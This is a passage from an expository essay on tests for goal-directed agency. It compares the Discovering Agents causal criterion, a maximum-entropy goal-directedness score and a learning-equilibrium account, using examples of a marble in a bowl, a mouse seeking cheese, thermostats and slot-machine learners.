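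We can test the marble by cutting a hole in the bottom of the bowl and fitting a trapdoor that opens whenever something comes within 1 cm. The marble rolls down as before and falls through. A small robotic car might also go to the bottom, because there is a charger there. Before we installed the trapdoor, the car and the marble could have had the same attractor and the same basin. But if the car chooses where to park by working out whether it will be able to charge, it will stay on the wall once it learns about the trapdoor.

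The marble does respond to some changes in its surroundings. If we move the bowl, it comes to rest somewhere else, because the move changes what acts on it. The trapdoor changes only the consequences of where the marble goes, and the marble's path down to the trapdoor doesn't depend on those consequences.

We can rule out that the marble is still an agent, one that cares about reaching the bottom and doesn't mind falling, by changing how its movements affect whether it gets there. We put the bowl on a motorized tray that moves it 2 cm for every 1 cm the marble moves, in the same direction. A marble that starts 1 cm to the right of the bottom rolls left, the bowl moves left twice as fast, and the gap grows. Under our usual equation with k = 1 per second, the marble reaches the rim, 12 cm out, after about 2.5 seconds. If it had moved 1 cm to the right instead, the bottom would have moved 2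 cm to the right and ended up directly underneath it, so a system that chose its movements in order to reach the bottom would have moved right.

### The formal criterion

Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise by extending a structural causal model. For each ordinary variable V, they add a *mechanism variable*, Ṽ, which represents the rule by which V depends on its direct causes. They can then ask whether changing one rule changes another.

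In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of only 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

because it can also get the cheese by slipping left when the cheese happens to be there. Here is how the best choice changes with the two rules.

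| Probability of going the chosen way | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Let D be the mouse's choice and W some other variable, such as whether it gets the cheese. If changing W̃ changes D̃, we draw an arrow from W̃ to D̃. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

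1. D̃ still responds to W̃ when we stop W from affecting anything else.
2. D̃ no longer responds to W̃ when we stop D from affecting anything else.

If there is a terminal arrow from W̃ to D̃, then D is a decision and W is something the agent values for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese is terminal because the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is, even if getting the cheese has no further effects. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

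In the trapdoor case, let D be where the marble goes and W be whether it falls into the bin. Rewiring the trapdoor doesn't change how the marble rolls, so there is no arrow. The second condition excludes any arrow we might get by treating the shape of the bowl as a rule that the marble responds to. If we lock the trapdoor, so that it no longer matters where the marble goes, the marble still follows the shape of the bowl. The mouse, by contrast, would lose its preference for one side if its choice made no difference.

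Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to any change in the rules, which requires it to be aware of the change. A person who walks over a hidden trapdoor also falls in, but she is still an agent. The mouse can become aware of a change by learning from repeated trials. We can give the marble the same opportunity by dropping it into the bowl a thousand times, but it will fall through the trapdoor every time.

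### Systems that have stopped adapting

A thermostat fails this test as well. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will make a cold room colder. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

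They treat artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training is over and the policy is fixed, it generally doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, so the finished policy generally doesn't count as an agent.

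The same applies to evolved behaviour. If Parker's dung flies inherit a fixed copulation time, no individual fly will change it when females become harder to find. But natural selection could change it over many generations, so the evolving population passes the test even though the individual flies fail.

This is awkward because many systems people want to classify are the finished products of such a process. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right about thermostats, but it makes the result of the test depend on how far back we look. Suppose a potter shaped our bowl to collect marbles at a particular spot, and would have put the low point elsewhere if that spot had had a trapdoor. Then the marble, the bowl and the potter together pass the test. A marble in a natural hollow in a rock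 moves in the same way, but fails however far back we look.

The result also depends on which variables we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues note that if we leave out a real decision, the procedure labels its effects as decisions. Suppose a robot places the marble in the bowl and, when it has information about the trapdoor, avoids it. If our model includes the marble's position but not the robot, the procedure will label that position a decision.

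### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection to this procedure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, though MacDermott and his co-author Tom Everitt also helped write *Discovering Agents*. The definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. We can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when we include them. They also want a measure that comes in degrees instead of a yes or no.

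They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

1. Choose a variable that may be a decision and a goal that it may serve.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible.
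3. Of these policies, take the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
4. Score how much better it predicts that behaviour than random guessing does.

The second step allows for agents that pursue a goal badly. For example, suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can tell where it is moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the score is

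0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give this mouse a negative score instead.

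They prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. They tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal while the wind blows it towards a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's behaviour more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because more policies then succeed and success is weaker evidence of trying. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea that hitting a smaller target is a greater achievement.

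But the marble scores 0.69 on this measure, the same as the perfect mouse, because "it is trying to reach the bottom" perfectly predicts which way it moves. Let the first variable be the side on which someone releases the marble, the decision be the direction in which it moves, and the goal be reaching the bottom. A marble released on either side always moves toward the other.

The measure can't exclude the marble because it compares the goal only with random guessing. "It rolls downhill" predicts the marble's behaviour as well as the goal does, so Yudkowsky would say the goal is unnecessary. Dennett's idea also seems to require comparing the goal with other descriptions, since attributing a goal isn't much help if a simple physical description works as well.

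MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. They also acknowledge that the measure covers only the circumstances in which we observe the system. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones, and the motorized tray is an intervention of this type. On the tray, "it is trying to reach the bottom" wrongly predicts that the marble will move uphill, while "it rolls downhill" predicts its motion correctly.

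### Goals as equilibria

The attractor account and these tests are most closely connected in work on learning. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, models how a system changes while it learns, then derives a second model of how it behaves once learning has settled. The second model describes equilibria between agents and their environment, and under certain conditions we can read it as a model of goal-directed behaviour.

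One of his examples is a learner that repeatedly chooses between several options and receives a reward each time. Suppose it has two slot machines, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30%. A good learner ends up playing the first machine nearly all the time, whichever it preferred at first. This policy is an attractor, and an equilibrium explanation of it would leave out the learner's early choices. If we swap the machines' payout rates, the attractor moves, and the learner ends up playing the other machine.

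This also helps explain why the arrows in *Discovering Agents* seem to run backwards, from an action's consequences to the action. In Ånestrand's detailed model, every arrow runs forwards in time. The learner plays a machine, the reward changes its policy, and the new policy affects what it plays next. The arrow from payouts to policy summarizes the results of many earlier plays.

Ånestrand thinks an agent's behaviour has to settle down, because someone who keeps changing their mind drastically isn't pursuing anything consistently. But the behaviour also has to start adapting again if the environment changes. He says that if learning would lead to the same policy in every environment, that policy can't be adapted to a goal.

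The learner has to converge, and where it converges has to depend on the environment. The marble's resting place also depends on its environment, since it moves with the bowl. But a resting place isn't a policy, and the marble rolls by the same rule on every trial, whatever happened on earlier ones. Ånestrand says that not every model of this kind represents an agent.

### Do the tests depend on a theory of explanation?

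Someone who agrees with Sober can accept all these results, which are claims about what would happen if the thermostat lost its sensor, the cheese moved or a trapdoor opened. Woodward bases his account of explanation on such claims, but a heating engineer can use them to test a thermostat without holding any view about explanation.

The tests differ in how much causal information they require. Yudkowsky's measure requires only a ranking of outcomes and a probability for each, so we can calculate it without knowing any causes, although we may need to know some to choose a sensible baseline. Bostock's test and *Discovering Agents* both require facts about interventions, but those facts don't have to explain why the marble is at the bottom.

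Kenton and colleagues do have an explanatory idea in mind, however. They want to find systems that are, in Dennett's phrase, "moved by reasons", and they say that an agent chooses an action because it expects a certain outcome. We can observe that the mouse would have gone left if the cheese had been on the left. But to conclude that it went right *because* the cheese was on the right, we have to assume that this kind of dependence can explain behaviour. Most people would accept that explanation without asking which of the mouse's neurons fired, so it is hard to see why an explanation of the marble should have to include its path down the wall.

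The attractor account is less useful here, because we can't use it to predict whether the marble or the robotic car will avoid the trapdoor. A defender could add facts about how each would respond to the trapdoor and call them part of the system's structure, but the difference-maker account already relies on those facts.

Tests that use counterfactuals also inherit their problems, such as backups. With the robotic arm standing by, removing either the bowl or the arm alone leaves the marble in the same place after a minute. Each therefore scores 0 bits by the baseline in the wiki's summary, although removing both would give the pair 10.2. Bostock's test does better if we check early. Three seconds after a nudge, the wall still scores 4.3 bits, because the arm hasn't moved yet. After a minute, the wall no longer scores any bits, because the marble is back at the bottom whether or not the wall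 responded.
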